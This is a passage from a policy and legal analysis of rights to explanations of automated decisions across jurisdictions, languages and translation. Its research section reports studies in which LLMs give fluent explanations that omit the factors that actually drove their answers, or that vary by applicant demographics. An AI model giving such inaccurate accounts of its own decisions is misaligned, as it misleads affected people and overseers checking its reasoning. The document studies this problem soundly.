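The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, an internal government rule, requires Canadian departments to give a "meaningful explanation" of how and why an automated decision was made. Before the government revised the directive in 2025, departments had to give this explanation with any decision that denied someone a benefit or service, unless they had rated the system at the lowest of four impact levels. At that level, a general explanation on a website was enough.

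The 2025 version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making keeps the duty to explain how and why a decision was made, according to Mabkhout's *Directive* (2026). Draft wording in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would also have departments describe the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used that output. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make systems that predate 24 June 2025 comply, according to Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*.

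The directive covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to generative AI and to decisions that an officer makes with a system's help, even if the system only summarises the file. Drafting documents is outside the scope if it doesn't affect anyone's rights. An LLM that only words a refusal might therefore fall outside the directive, but the department would still have to explain any other system that contributed to the decision.

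Section 22 of Canada's *Official Languages Act* gives anyone the right to communicate with the head office of a federal institution, and receive its services, in English or French. The same right applies to other offices if they are in the capital region or if demand for the language is significant. In the Government of Canada's *Federal institutions must send their mass communications in both official languages* (2020), the Commissioner of Official Languages advises institutions to find out each recipient's preferred official language and use it.

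The Official Languages Act applies even though the directive's list of related laws, at least in the 2024 versions, leaves it out. If a department's head office in Ottawa refuses a permit to a French speaker in Vancouver, it must explain the refusal to her in French. A Punjabi speaker in the same city is entitled to an explanation only in English or French.

The language right is stronger than the right to an explanation. Someone who receives the explanation in the wrong official language can complain to the Commissioner and then go to the Federal Court. Mabkhout points out that the directive offers no concrete remedy to the people affected by decisions, because its sanctions apply only within the government. Those people can still ask a court to review the decision, including the adequacy of its reasons, under general administrative law.

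Compliance also seems patchy. The directive requires a published impact assessment before a system goes into use. Mabkhout counts 32 of these, compared with more than 400 AI systems in the government's register, though not all of those systems fall under the directive and some were still in development.

The Canada Revenue Agency, which pays child benefit, is subject to the Official Languages Act but not the directive. If the agency cuts a parent's benefit, the parent can insist on a letter in French but can't use the directive to demand that the letter explain how an algorithm contributed to the decision.

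### Quebec

Quebec legislation includes a right to an explanation, and its wording suggests that the explanation must give the actual cause of the decision. A reform known as Law 25 added this right as section 12.1 of the *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (LégisQuébec, 1993), and it has applied since September 2023. A company that bases a decision exclusively on automated processing of personal information must say so by the time it announces the decision. If the person asks, it must also disclose the information it used and "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision".

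The person can then have mistakes corrected and put their case to an employee who can review the decision. Section 11 requires the company to keep the information used to make the decision for at least a year. That information would help the company rerun a disputed decision if it has also kept the same version of the model.

Section 12.1 does not specify a language, but the Charter of the French Language requires companies that serve consumers in Quebec to respect their right to be informed and served in French. If an online insurer uses an LLM to refuse a customer in Montreal and explain the refusal in English, the customer can demand the explanation in French. The insurer may answer in English if the customer prefers, but the Charter does not require it to.

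The two duties apply together only if the decision is fully automated. If an underwriter refuses a customer after reading a language model's recommendation, the customer is still entitled to service in French but not to reasons under section 12.1.

Law 25 gives people a similar right to an explanation from public bodies, according to Raymond Chabot Grant Thornton's *Law 25*. The Charter makes French the default language for these explanations, with exceptions for, among others, people eligible for schooling in English and immigrants in their first six months. Someone outside those groups who reads only English may receive an explanation they can't understand. They could invoke another exception, for cases where natural justice requires a different language, because they have little chance to respond to an explanation they can't read.

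Federal privacy law, which covers companies in most of the rest of Canada, does not yet contain a comparable right to an explanation. The government tabled Bill C-36, its third attempt since 2020 to reform that law, on 15 June 2026, according to Blakes' *Data Governor* (2026). Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) reports that the bill would impose duties on organisations that automate decisions in certain circumstances.

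### Switzerland

Swiss data protection law resembles the GDPR. Under Article 21 of the Federal Act on Data Protection, whose current version took effect in September 2023, a company must tell people about a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal effect on them or a considerable adverse one. They can ask to give their view and to have a human review the decision. The law makes an exception to these duties if the decision concerns a contract and grants what the person asked for, so a lender that refuses a loan isn't exempt on this ground.

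Article 25 adds a right to learn the logic behind the decision, normally within 30 days of a request. When the Swiss government proposed the law in 2017, it said companies need to disclose only the algorithm's basic assumptions, not the algorithm itself. For a credit score, these would include the kinds of information used and their weight. The Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet* does not bind Swiss courts, so a company's duty to explain how it reached an individual result is less clear in Switzerland than in the EU.

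The Act does not specify a language. The accompanying ordinance requires the answer to a request to be comprehensible, which raises the same problem as "intelligible" in the GDPR. A Zurich bank that refuses an Italian speaker could argue that clear German is comprehensible. That argument would be weaker if the bank had dealt with the customer in Italian.

Federal authorities have much clearer duties. They must give reasons for their written decisions, whether or not they used a computer. They normally conduct a case in the official language the person used, so the Italian speaker in Zurich who applies to a federal office in Italian should receive the decision and its reasons in Italian. Romansh speakers can also use their language with federal authorities. When someone speaks none of the official languages, the authorities should, if possible, use a language that person understands.

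Swiss cantonal authorities, which handle matters such as social assistance, fall outside the federal data protection act. The constitutional right to a hearing still obliges them to give reasons, but each canton chooses its own official languages. The welfare office in Zurich can write to an Italian speaker in German. In Graubünden, where German, Romansh and Italian are all official, the cantonal administration would have to accept Italian.

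### India

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has the most generous language rule of these laws, but that rule does not apply to explanations. A company that asks for consent to use personal data must offer the request, and a notice describing the data and the purpose of using them, in English or any of the 22 languages in the Eighth Schedule to the constitution. A Santali speaker can therefore read in Santali that a company will use her data to assess her, but if the assessment goes against her, the Act does not entitle her to an explanation in any language.

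The Act contains no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR. Its right of access covers a summary of the person's data, what the company does with the data and whom it shares them with. One provision on decisions requires a company to ensure that data it is likely to use for a decision about someone are complete, accurate and consistent. But a person who isn't given reasons for the decision may not know which item to challenge.

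The duties on notices, consent and access start in May 2027, under the timetable the government set when it published the rules under the Act in November 2025. The provisions on the new Data Protection Board came into force as soon as the rules were published.

Other Indian rules partly fill the gap. In its fair practices codes, the Reserve Bank of India has told banks to give loan applicants the main reasons for a refusal in writing. It has also told non-bank lenders to write to borrowers in the local language or a language the borrower understands. Because these instructions apply to different lenders, they do not clearly give applicants a right to reasons in their own language.

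India's Right to Information Act of 2005 requires public authorities to give affected people the reasons for administrative decisions. It also requires them to consider the local language when they publish information. This language duty is weaker than a right to choose a language, and it is unclear whether it covers a letter to an individual.

### United States

Regulation B, the US rule with the strictest wording on accurate reasons, lets lenders choose the language of their disclosures, as long as they provide them in English on request. A lender in Los Angeles that advertises and takes applications in Spanish can therefore send its refusals in English only.

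California's Civil Code section 1632 applies to businesses that negotiate certain agreements, including many consumer loans, mainly in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean. The business must give the customer a translation of the agreement in that language before the customer signs. Someone who is refused a loan has no agreement to sign, so the section does not require the business to translate the reasons for the refusal.

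An applicant could argue that a lender discriminates by national origin if it markets in Spanish but sends refusals in English. That argument has become harder to make under federal lending law since the July 2026 revision of Regulation B narrowed the rules on indirect discrimination.

Most private US health plans must give specific reasons when they deny a claim. If at least 10% of a county's residents are literate only in the same non-English language, the plan must provide the notice in that language on request. Its English notices must also include a line in that language explaining how to get help. Medicaid notices must also state specific reasons and be accessible to people with limited English.

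Another rule, 45 CFR 92.201, requires health programmes that receive federal money to take reasonable steps to provide meaningful access for each person with limited English. In October 2025, a federal court struck down gender identity provisions in the 2024 regulation that contains this rule, but not the language provisions.

Executive Order 14224 of 1 March 2025 made English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order that had told federal agencies to plan for people with limited English. It did not repeal the health-care rules, because a president cannot cancel a statute or a formal regulation by declaring an official language. The order lets agencies keep their services in other languages, but in July 2025 the Justice Department encouraged them to cut multilingual services they consider inessential. Federal agencies may therefore translate fewer letters than before,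 except where a specific law requires translation.

### Rules on machine translation

Two of these countries have rules on machine translation that could apply to a refusal letter. In the United States, 45 CFR 92.201 requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to the person's rights or benefits, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex or technical language. A notice that a programme will stop paying for someone's treatment meets at least the first condition.

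In May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* made GCtranslate, the government's own AI tool, the default for routine internal translation. The notice requires departments to have a professional translator review "high-impact" translations, such as public-facing ones. A letter refusing someone a benefit should count as high-impact, though the notice does not mention individual decisions. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCTranslate presentation* warns staff that translation errors could lead to legal proceedings or violate the Official Languages Act.

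These rules assume that someone writes a text in one language and a machine translates it into another. But an LLM can also write the Spanish or French letter directly from the file. The translator then has no source text to compare it with, so an organisation could argue that the review requirement does not apply. In US health care, the general duty to provide accurate language assistance would still apply. A cautious organisation would still ask a qualified person to check the letter.

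Neither rule requires that the translator receive test results from the original decision, so the review can catch a mistranslation but not a reason that was wrong in the original.

### Where the duties meet

The table sorts the main situations by whether the affected person has a right to reasons, a right to a particular language, or both.

| Decision | Duty to explain | Language duty | Result |
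|---|---|---|---|
| South African lender refuses credit | Dominant reason, on request | An official language the consumer understands, as far as reasonable | Both, in one Act |
| South African company rejects someone by automated profiling, outside credit | Enough about the logic to respond | None specified | Explanation only |
| Canadian federal department refuses a benefit with a system's help | Meaningful explanation | English or French, subject to the rules on local offices | Both, but the directive gives no individual remedy |
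| Canada Revenue Agency cuts a benefit | Outside the directive | English or French, subject to the rules on local offices | Language only, under these two rules |
| Quebec company refuses a consumer by fully automated means | Reasons and principal factors, on request | French | Both |
| Swiss federal authority refuses an application | Reasons with the decision | Ordinarily the official language the person used | Both |
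| Swiss company refuses a customer by fully automated means | Logic of the decision, on request | None specified | Explanation only |
| Indian company outside banking rejects a customer | None in the data protection act | English or one of 22 languages, for notices and consent requests from May 2027 | Language only, and not for the decision |
| US lender refuses credit | Specific principal reasons | None | Explanation only |
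| US private health plan denies a claim | Specific reasons | On request, in counties that reach the 10% threshold | Both in those counties |
| US employer rejects a job applicant without using a consumer report | No general federal duty | No general federal duty | Neither |

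## Does an explanation stay accurate when the language changes?

The Brussels bank can get a Dutch explanation from its LLM in several ways, and the true reason for a decision can be lost at different points in each. Most tests of faithfulness used English, so the bank can't assume that a model that explains its decisions accurately in English will also do so in Dutch.

### Three ways to produce a Dutch letter

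| Pipeline | How it works | Where errors can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in Dutch | The model reads the file, decides and explains in Dutch | The model may decide less accurately in Dutch, or explain itself less faithfully |
| Decide in English, explain in Dutch | The model works from an English file and English instructions, then writes the letter directly in Dutch | Someone may mistranslate the applicant's own words for the file. The model may also pick different reasons when it switches language, and there is no English letter to compare |
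| Write in English, then translate | The model decides and writes the letter in English, and a person or a machine translates it | The English letter may be unfaithful, and the translation may add mistakes |

*Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026) points out that if translation alone preserves performance, financial institutions can reuse one system across markets instead of rebuilding it for each language. But a system can keep giving the right answers in a new language while its explanations get worse.

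Much of a loan file consists of numbers, which should survive a change of language fairly well, but what people write in their own words is more easily distorted. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank customer who reports in Hindi that a payment has left their account but has not arrived. A language model sometimes summarises this in English as a failed transaction. A colleague who read only the summary wouldn't know there was missing money to look for. If a model then rejected the customer's complaint on the basis of that summary, the mistake would have happened before the decision, and a faithful explanation of the decision would repeat it.

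### English explanations of texts in other languages

In their main experiment, Banerjee and colleagues studied the "English pivot", in which a model reads a text in another language and explains its answer in English. They gave two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (the e-SNLI dataset), checking claims against evidence (FEVER), and recognising hate speech (HateXplain). They machine-translated the English test texts into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, and bilingual annotators checked samples.

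For each text, the model gave a label, copied one to three phrases from the text as evidence, and wrote a short explanation. The copied phrases stayed in the language of the text even when the explanation was in English. The researchers then hid words and ran the model again to calculate two scores:

- Comprehensiveness is the share of texts for which hiding the cited phrases changes the label.
- Sufficiency is the share of texts for which the label stays the same when the model sees only the cited phrases.

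If hiding the missed payments in a loan file changed the model's decision from refusal to approval, comprehensiveness would rise. Sufficiency would rise if the model still refused the loan when shown only the missed payments.

Comprehensiveness was lower with English explanations in all 24 comparisons (four languages, three tasks and two models), while accuracy never changed by more than 0.01. The table shows Qwen's results for Hindi texts.

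| Task | Language of the explanation | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Hindi | 0.811 | 0.719 | 0.253 |
| e-SNLI | English | 0.806 | 0.461 | 0.387 |
| FEVER | Hindi | 0.741 | 0.579 | 0.334 |
| FEVER | English | 0.735 | 0.101 | 0.612 |
| HateXplain | Hindi | 0.691 | 0.616 | 0.312 |
| HateXplain | English | 0.687 | 0.567 | 0.361 |

Some of the falls were much smaller. When Llama judged hate speech in Hindi, comprehensiveness fell only from 0.820 to 0.804. Of the 24 differences, 5 were not statistically significant. Rewording the prompt had little effect. Qwen's scores for Hindi on e-SNLI typically varied by about 0.03 across five versions of the prompt, compared with the 0.258 gap between the two explanation languages.

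In one example, Qwen was given a Hindi text saying that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house. Asked whether it follows that she used an umbrella because of the rain, Qwen correctly answered that it does. Its Hindi explanation cited both the rain and the taking of the umbrella, and hiding those two phrases changed its answer. Its English explanation was fluent but cited only the rain, and hiding that phrase did not change the answer. The English explanation left out the fact that had probably decided the answer.

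Part of the difference in this example arises because hiding one phrase disturbs a text less than hiding two. But shorter evidence probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, because it would normally lower sufficiency, and sufficiency rose in all 24 comparisons. The researchers conclude that the models tended to cite phrases that made a neat summary, even though the models didn't depend on them.

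Asking for English may instead have made the models less likely to change their labels, whichever words the researchers hid. That would also lower comprehensiveness and raise sufficiency. Hiding the same number of random words in both conditions would help to tell the two explanations apart.

A reviewer who judged the explanations by how convincing they seemed might have preferred the less faithful ones. When Qwen explained Bengali texts from e-SNLI in English, the overlap between its evidence and the words in human explanations rose from 0.375 to 0.507, while comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, fell. People who rated a sample of explanations tended to find those with more overlap more convincing.

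For hate speech, the overlap often fell too. In one Chinese example, Llama cited a slur when it explained its label in Chinese. In English, it cited the post's general hostility instead of the slur, although hiding the words it cited did not change the label. If a platform passed on the English explanation, the user would be left to dispute the wrong reason.

Banerjee and colleagues tested English explanations of texts in other languages, but most language duties concern the opposite direction. The Brussels bank's model, for example, works in English and has to write in Dutch. The results apply more directly to a compliance officer who checks decisions on Dutch applications by reading explanations in English. Banerjee and colleagues advise against such checks in high-stakes settings and recommend testing faithfulness in the language of the input.

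Their figures are fairly encouraging about keeping the text and explanation in the same language. In 18 of the 24 comparisons, comprehensiveness was higher when both were in the other language than when both were in English. However, the models were less accurate in the other language every time, so an applicant might get a better-grounded explanation but a decision that is more likely to be wrong.

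### When the model knows less in a language

A model's written reasoning can also matter more to its answer outside English. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, ranging from English to Yoruba, a West African language with very little text online. The models wrote their reasoning before answering. Another model then tried to replace one word of that reasoning with its opposite, and the researchers checked whether the original answer became less probable.

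Let z be the probability of the original answer and z′ its probability after the change. The mistake affected an answer if:

log z − log z′ > 0.01

This is a low threshold, equal to a drop of about 1% of the original probability. On questions that test knowledge, such as medicine or world religions, the mistake affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. Far fewer answers actually changed. On world religions, 2% changed in English and about 10% in Yoruba.

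Resck and colleagues suggest that when a model can recall an answer in English, a mistake in its written reasoning need not change that answer. They suggest it can recall less in Yoruba, so its answer depends more often on the reasoning it has written. On maths and logic questions, which a model has to work out in any language, there was no such overall trend in the effect of one-word mistakes.

The models relied on their reasoning in Yoruba but were still not useful in that language. They produced valid reasoning and an answer for 97% of the questions in English but only 35% in Yoruba. Of those Yoruba answers, 31% were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

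Because so many Yoruba answers failed, the valid ones might be unrepresentative. The researchers therefore also looked at knowledge questions that a model had answered validly in both languages. The mistake changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times, so the gap isn't just due to the models validly answering different questions in each language.

### Why the two results are compatible

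In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee and colleagues found that English explanations of text in other languages were less faithful. They kept the input the same, changed only the language of the explanation, and tested the evidence that the model cited for its label. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck and colleagues found that reasoning in languages such as Yoruba could be more faithful, but they tested the reasoning that came before the answer, and they changed the language of the question, reasoning and answer together.

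A model could follow its Yoruba reasoning closely and still cite the wrong evidence when asked for an explanation in English. The Brussels letter is more like the cited evidence than the reasoning, because the model writes it after the decision.

A model's stated reasoning may leave out other factors that affected its answer, even when the model follows that reasoning. Resck and colleagues cite work by Onyame and colleagues that tested models in several languages and found that their reasoning almost never mentioned misleading hints in the prompt.

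### Which language does the model reason in?

When a bank gives its model a Dutch file and receives a Dutch letter, the model may still have reasoned in English. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) told eight open models to think in the language of the question, but many reasoned in English anyway. When the researchers began the reasoning with a short phrase in the language of the question, the models mostly continued in that language but often got fewer answers right. The table shows the effect on Qwen3-14B for general-knowledge questions.

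| Language | Reasoning in that language, after an instruction | Correct | Reasoning in that language, after an opening phrase | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1% | 74% | 89% | 64% |
| Spanish | 1% | 75% | 96% | 68% |
| Swahili | 2% | 48% | 96% | 24% |

But a 70-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek R1 became more accurate in Bengali, going from 51% to 62% correct. The tests did not include Dutch. If Dutch behaves like German, making the model reason in Dutch could produce a record that the applicant can read, but also lead to more wrong decisions. If the bank doesn't set the reasoning language, the model may decide in English and explain in Dutch without anyone having planned it.

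The researchers also swapped reasoning between languages. On school maths problems, one model's accuracy in Chinese fell to 40% when it had to use its own reasoning from the Telugu version of each problem, and its accuracy in Telugu rose to 87% when it used its reasoning from the Chinese version.

A model can therefore reason much better about the same problem in one language than in another. A borderline loan file might lead to a refusal in one language and an approval in another. If the letter explaining the decision listed only facts from the file, the applicant would not learn that the language had changed the outcome.

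Zhao and colleagues then changed a number in the last sentence of the reasoning to see whether the model would repeat the false number as its answer. One 32-billion-parameter model did so 12% of the time in English, 43% in German and 60% in Swahili. Models generally relied more on the reasoning outside English, and larger models relied on it less. Two Qwen3 models rarely copied the false number in any language, perhaps because they had seen the problems in training.

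These were maths problems, and Resck and colleagues found no clear trend when they tested such problems with one-word mistakes. The two tests differ because a false final number is easier to copy than a wrong word in the middle of an argument. Models also have plenty of German text to learn from, so a shortage of text can't be the only reason English stands out.

### Larger models in Persian

There is some evidence from larger models, though it concerns emotion in Persian texts rather than loans. In *Can LLMs Faithfully Explain Themselves in Low-Resource Languages?*, Mehrazar, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) asked four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to label the emotion in 300 texts and then name the five words that had most influenced each label. Hiding those words changed between 30% and 53% of the labels, depending on the model.

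For comparison, a similar test with Persian speakers gave 53%, so even the words people chose left many labels unchanged. The models agreed more with one another than with people about which words were important. People tended to pick emotional or colloquial expressions, while the models picked emotionally neutral words that were central to the meaning.

Mehrazar and colleagues concluded that none of the models was highly faithful. They did not run the same test in English, so the result cannot show whether Persian made the explanations worse.

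A 2026 study by Yazdani and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Persian Classification Tasks*, examined the effect of the prompt's language. According to a summary by Resck and colleagues, the choice of dataset and model affected faithfulness more than the prompt's language did. However, the study relied on an LLM as judge. This method can test whether the reasoning appears to support the answer, but not whether the model used that reasoning, so it is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness.

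### Translating a finished letter

If the bank has already tested an English letter that correctly names the missed payments, translating it carries a more familiar risk, and someone who reads both languages can check the translation.

The annotation scheme in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes two kinds of error that matter for a refusal letter. Under-translation makes the meaning too vague, and over-translation adds detail the original does not support. Suppose the English letter gives "three missed payments" as the reason. A letter in perfectly good Dutch could still mention only "payment problems", which would not tell the applicant what to look for in the bank's records, or say "three missed mortgage payments", which might lead them to check the wrong account.

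How well current systems translate depends on the text and the language. In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025), experts compared English translations of texts from 33 companies. LLM translations guided by specifications contained fewer errors than the companies' official translations, which had especially many style errors. When *TransLaw* (2025) tested LLMs on Hong Kong court judgments, the official human translation was still better in coherence and style.

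Language models have more difficulty with languages that have less text. *Towards English* (2026) tested a translation model, fine-tuned for the purpose, on legal texts in English and Mizo, a language of north-east India. In 50 of 230 passages with legal terms, the model kept an English word, such as "evidence", that the human translator had put into Mizo. In 19 others, it made the opposite mistake and replaced a word, such as "affidavit", that the translator had kept in English. If a bank's letter explaining a decision contained the first kind of mistake, it would nominally be in the right language but leave an important word in English.

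None of these three experiments used letters to individuals. A refusal letter is much shorter and simpler than a court judgment, so a current LLM may well translate it better. But an average score for a whole text could overstate how reliable the translation is. If the only mistake in a 200-word letter is that three missed payments become thirteen, the translation will score well but misinform the applicant about the one fact they need to check.

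### Unequal explanations in a single language

Letters can differ in quality even when they are all in English. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models pairs of prompts that differed only in signs of a person's gender, race, age or religion, such as their name. Each prompt stated a decision about a job, loan, medical priority or legal risk, and the model had to explain it.

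Explanations for Muslim applicants contained on average 1.55 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christian applicants. Explanations for women were about 17 words longer than those for men and gave 1.25 more reasons. Explanations for racial minorities differed only slightly from those for White applicants in length and number of reasons, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The differences varied greatly between models. The two explanations in a pair differed in length by an average of 74 words for Qwen3 32B and about 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. Veldanda also told the two models with the largest differences either to ignore personal characteristics or to explain equally thoroughly for everyone. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone or reading level.

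The study reports significant differences on all eight of its measures, but this is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because it tested only whether the size of the difference within each pair was above zero. Any two texts will usually differ a little in length, even if both names come from the same group. The direction of the differences is more informative, but the evidence there is thin. Only 4 of 25 comparisons of direction were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. The results on religion come from only eight scenarios, each given to five models.

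Every prompt and explanation in the study was in English, so it cannot show whether people get worse explanations in some languages than in others. A name may suggest that someone speaks another language, but the experiment did not separate that from the name's other associations. It also did not measure whether the explanations were true. The prompts supplied the decisions, so the models were not explaining decisions they had made themselves.

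To find out whether Dutch speakers get worse letters than French speakers, the Brussels bank would have to run matching files in both languages and compare the reasons in the letters with the factors that drove each decision. Word counts would be a poor guide, because one Dutch word often takes three in French and because a long letter can still leave out the missed payments behind a decision.

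## Who is liable when the explanation is wrong?

Suppose the Brussels applicant believes the letter about low income, acts on it and loses money. The bank sent the letter, but another company may have supplied the model, and a third may have translated the text. Who has to pay, and how much, depends on what was wrong with the letter and what kind of loss followed.

### Four kinds of mistake

| What went wrong | Whom to sue | Main legal basis in the EU | Loss that counts | What the applicant must show |
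|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank gave no adequate explanation | The bank | Articles 15 and 82 GDPR | Distress or financial loss caused by the lack of an explanation | The request, the inadequate reply and the loss |
| The explanation gave a false reason | The bank | Articles 15 and 82 GDPR; national tort law | Distress, or money lost by acting on the false reason | That something else decided the case, and the loss |
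| The translation changed a correct reason | The bank, and perhaps the translator | Articles 12, 15 and 82 GDPR; national tort law | Distress, or money lost by acting on the mistranslation | Both texts and the loss |
| The explanation gave a true reason but hid an unlawful one | The bank | Anti-discrimination law | The discriminatory refusal itself | Facts that suggest discrimination, which the bank must then disprove |

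In the last row, the letter correctly cites missed payments but omits that the model also counted a foreign surname against the applicant. The applicant's main complaint is then about the decision, not the letter. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive, once someone establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove that it did not discriminate.

Refusing to give information can be one of those facts. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a refusal to give her any information could count as evidence. A letter that gives one true reason makes this argument harder to make, because the bank can cite it as proof that it was open.

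### Fines under the GDPR

Article 83(5) of the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Articles 12 to 22. These include the rules on clear language, access and automated decisions. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €80 million.

Actual fines for poor explanations have been much lower. In May 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. The bank had automatically rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit history and a high income, and had not properly explained why when he asked.

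Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for a similar failing (HmbBfDI, *Zwischenbilanz 2025*, 2025). An automated system had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit, and the company did not adequately explain why when they asked. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated and improved its procedures.

Both decisions concern automated refusals, but neither authority attributed the inadequate explanations to an LLM. The decisions show that regulators will fine a lender for explaining too little. A fluent but false letter is harder for regulators to detect, because the customer has less reason to complain.

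Fines go to the state, not the applicant. A regulator can also order the bank to provide a proper explanation, which may be more useful to the applicant and is free to request. Belgium exempts most public authorities from GDPR fines, so a public welfare centre that sent a false explanation would normally face only an order or a reprimand.

### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial and non-material damage. In *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that the person must prove damage as well as a breach, but that the damage doesn't have to reach any threshold of seriousness. In *Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23, 2025), it accepted that negative feelings such as fear or annoyance can count as non-material damage. The payment is meant to compensate the person, so a court can't increase it to punish the company for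 behaving badly.

In March 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026) that a breach of the right of access can itself justify compensation. The Court rejected the argument that Article 82 covers only damage caused by processing data, and that a poor answer to a question isn't processing. The claimant had subscribed to an optician's newsletter and asked for access to his data 13 days later. When the optician refused, he claimed at least €1,000, according to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026). The right to have an automated decision explained is part of the right of access, so the ruling should also cover a missing or false explanation.

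The Court added that non-material damage can include uncertainty about whether a company has processed someone's data. A refused borrower knows that the bank processed their data but not why it refused them. The Court has not decided whether uncertainty about the reason counts, so the borrower would do better to prove actual anxiety or annoyance.

The optician suspected that the man made such requests only to claim compensation. The Court held that a company can refuse a request if it proves the person made it with abusive intent, and that people can't recover compensation for damage caused mainly by their own conduct. The ruling is unlikely to hurt a claim by someone who applied for a loan because they needed it.

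Financial loss depends on what the applicant would have done with the true reason. Suppose the bank's records of missed payments were wrong. A correct letter would have led the applicant to have them corrected and borrow €5,000 from the bank at 7% interest. Because of the false letter, they borrowed the same amount elsewhere at 12%. If they repay the whole sum after a year, the extra interest is:

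€5,000 × (0.12 − 0.07) = €250

If the applicant really had missed the payments, a letter giving the true reason would not have got them the loan. The bank would then not owe the €250, but it might owe compensation for distress or for money the applicant spent because of the false letter.

### Which AI Act penalty covers Article 86?

The AI Act's main list of provisions that deployers can be fined for breaching does not include the duty to explain in Article 86. The list is in Article 99(4), which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces as amended. It includes the deployer's duties under Article 26 and allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

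A breach of Article 86 can still carry a penalty. Article 99(1) requires member states to set penalties for "any infringement" of the Act. They can choose warnings or other measures instead of fines, so the consequences may vary by country.

Some AI developers face stricter rules. The AI Omnibus gave the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for certain systems whose developer also built the underlying model. For these systems, the AI Office can impose the higher fines for breaches of any applicable provision, including those missing from the list. If an AI company screened job applicants with a system built on its own model, it could face a fine of up to 3% of turnover for failing to explain a rejection. An employer that bought the same system would face only the penalty in national law.

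The AI Office is unlikely to supervise banks over credit decisions, because the rule excludes systems that financial institutions provide if their financial supervisor already oversees them under the Act.

A false explanation could also lead to a separate fine. Article 99(5) sets fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving incorrect or misleading answers to an authority's request for information. If a regulator asked why the bank refused the loan and the bank forwarded the model's text about income, the bank could breach this rule too.

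Article 85 lets anyone complain to the relevant authority about a breach of the Act, but an affected person would have to claim compensation under other law.

### Is a bad explanation a defective product?

EU product liability law makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they were not careless. The EU's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly covers software. It will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

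Lawmakers included software in the directive because companies sell it separately and as part of other products, and because running it can cause damage. Software counts as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, so AI developers can't avoid the rules by arguing that they only provide an online service. The directive treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

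However, the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Recital 24 excludes financial loss that does not result from such damage, as well as discrimination and breaches of privacy on their own. The directive therefore does not cover the €250 in extra interest, even if the model was defective.

The case is stronger if a false explanation affects someone's health. Suppose an insurer's LLM rejects a claim for a treatment because the form was missing a diagnosis code, but the letter cites a policy exclusion. The patient gives up instead of correcting the form, and becomes seriously ill. Under the directive, damage includes physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. Wages lost because of the injury are covered too.

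The patient would still have to overcome the rule that information is not a product. In *Krone* (C-65/20, 2021), decided under the old directive, a newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

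The new directive also excludes information, such as media files and e-books. The insurer or the developer could argue that a letter is information too. The patient could reply that the software produced the false statement while it was running, whereas an e-book contains what someone wrote. The directive does not settle this.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Belgium's government approved a preliminary draft bill in July, according to the SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre's *Transposition de la directive européenne relative à la responsabilité* (2026). Maistriaux, Vandenbussche and Hambückers wrote in August that many countries had not yet formally started (*Belgium moves to transpose new Product Liability Directive*, 2026). The earlier directive, which also excludes purely financial loss, still covers products placed on the market before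 the changeover.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate directive for claims that depend on fault, but later withdrew it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault had caused the damage. This could have helped people who suspected that an explanation was false but had no access to the system.

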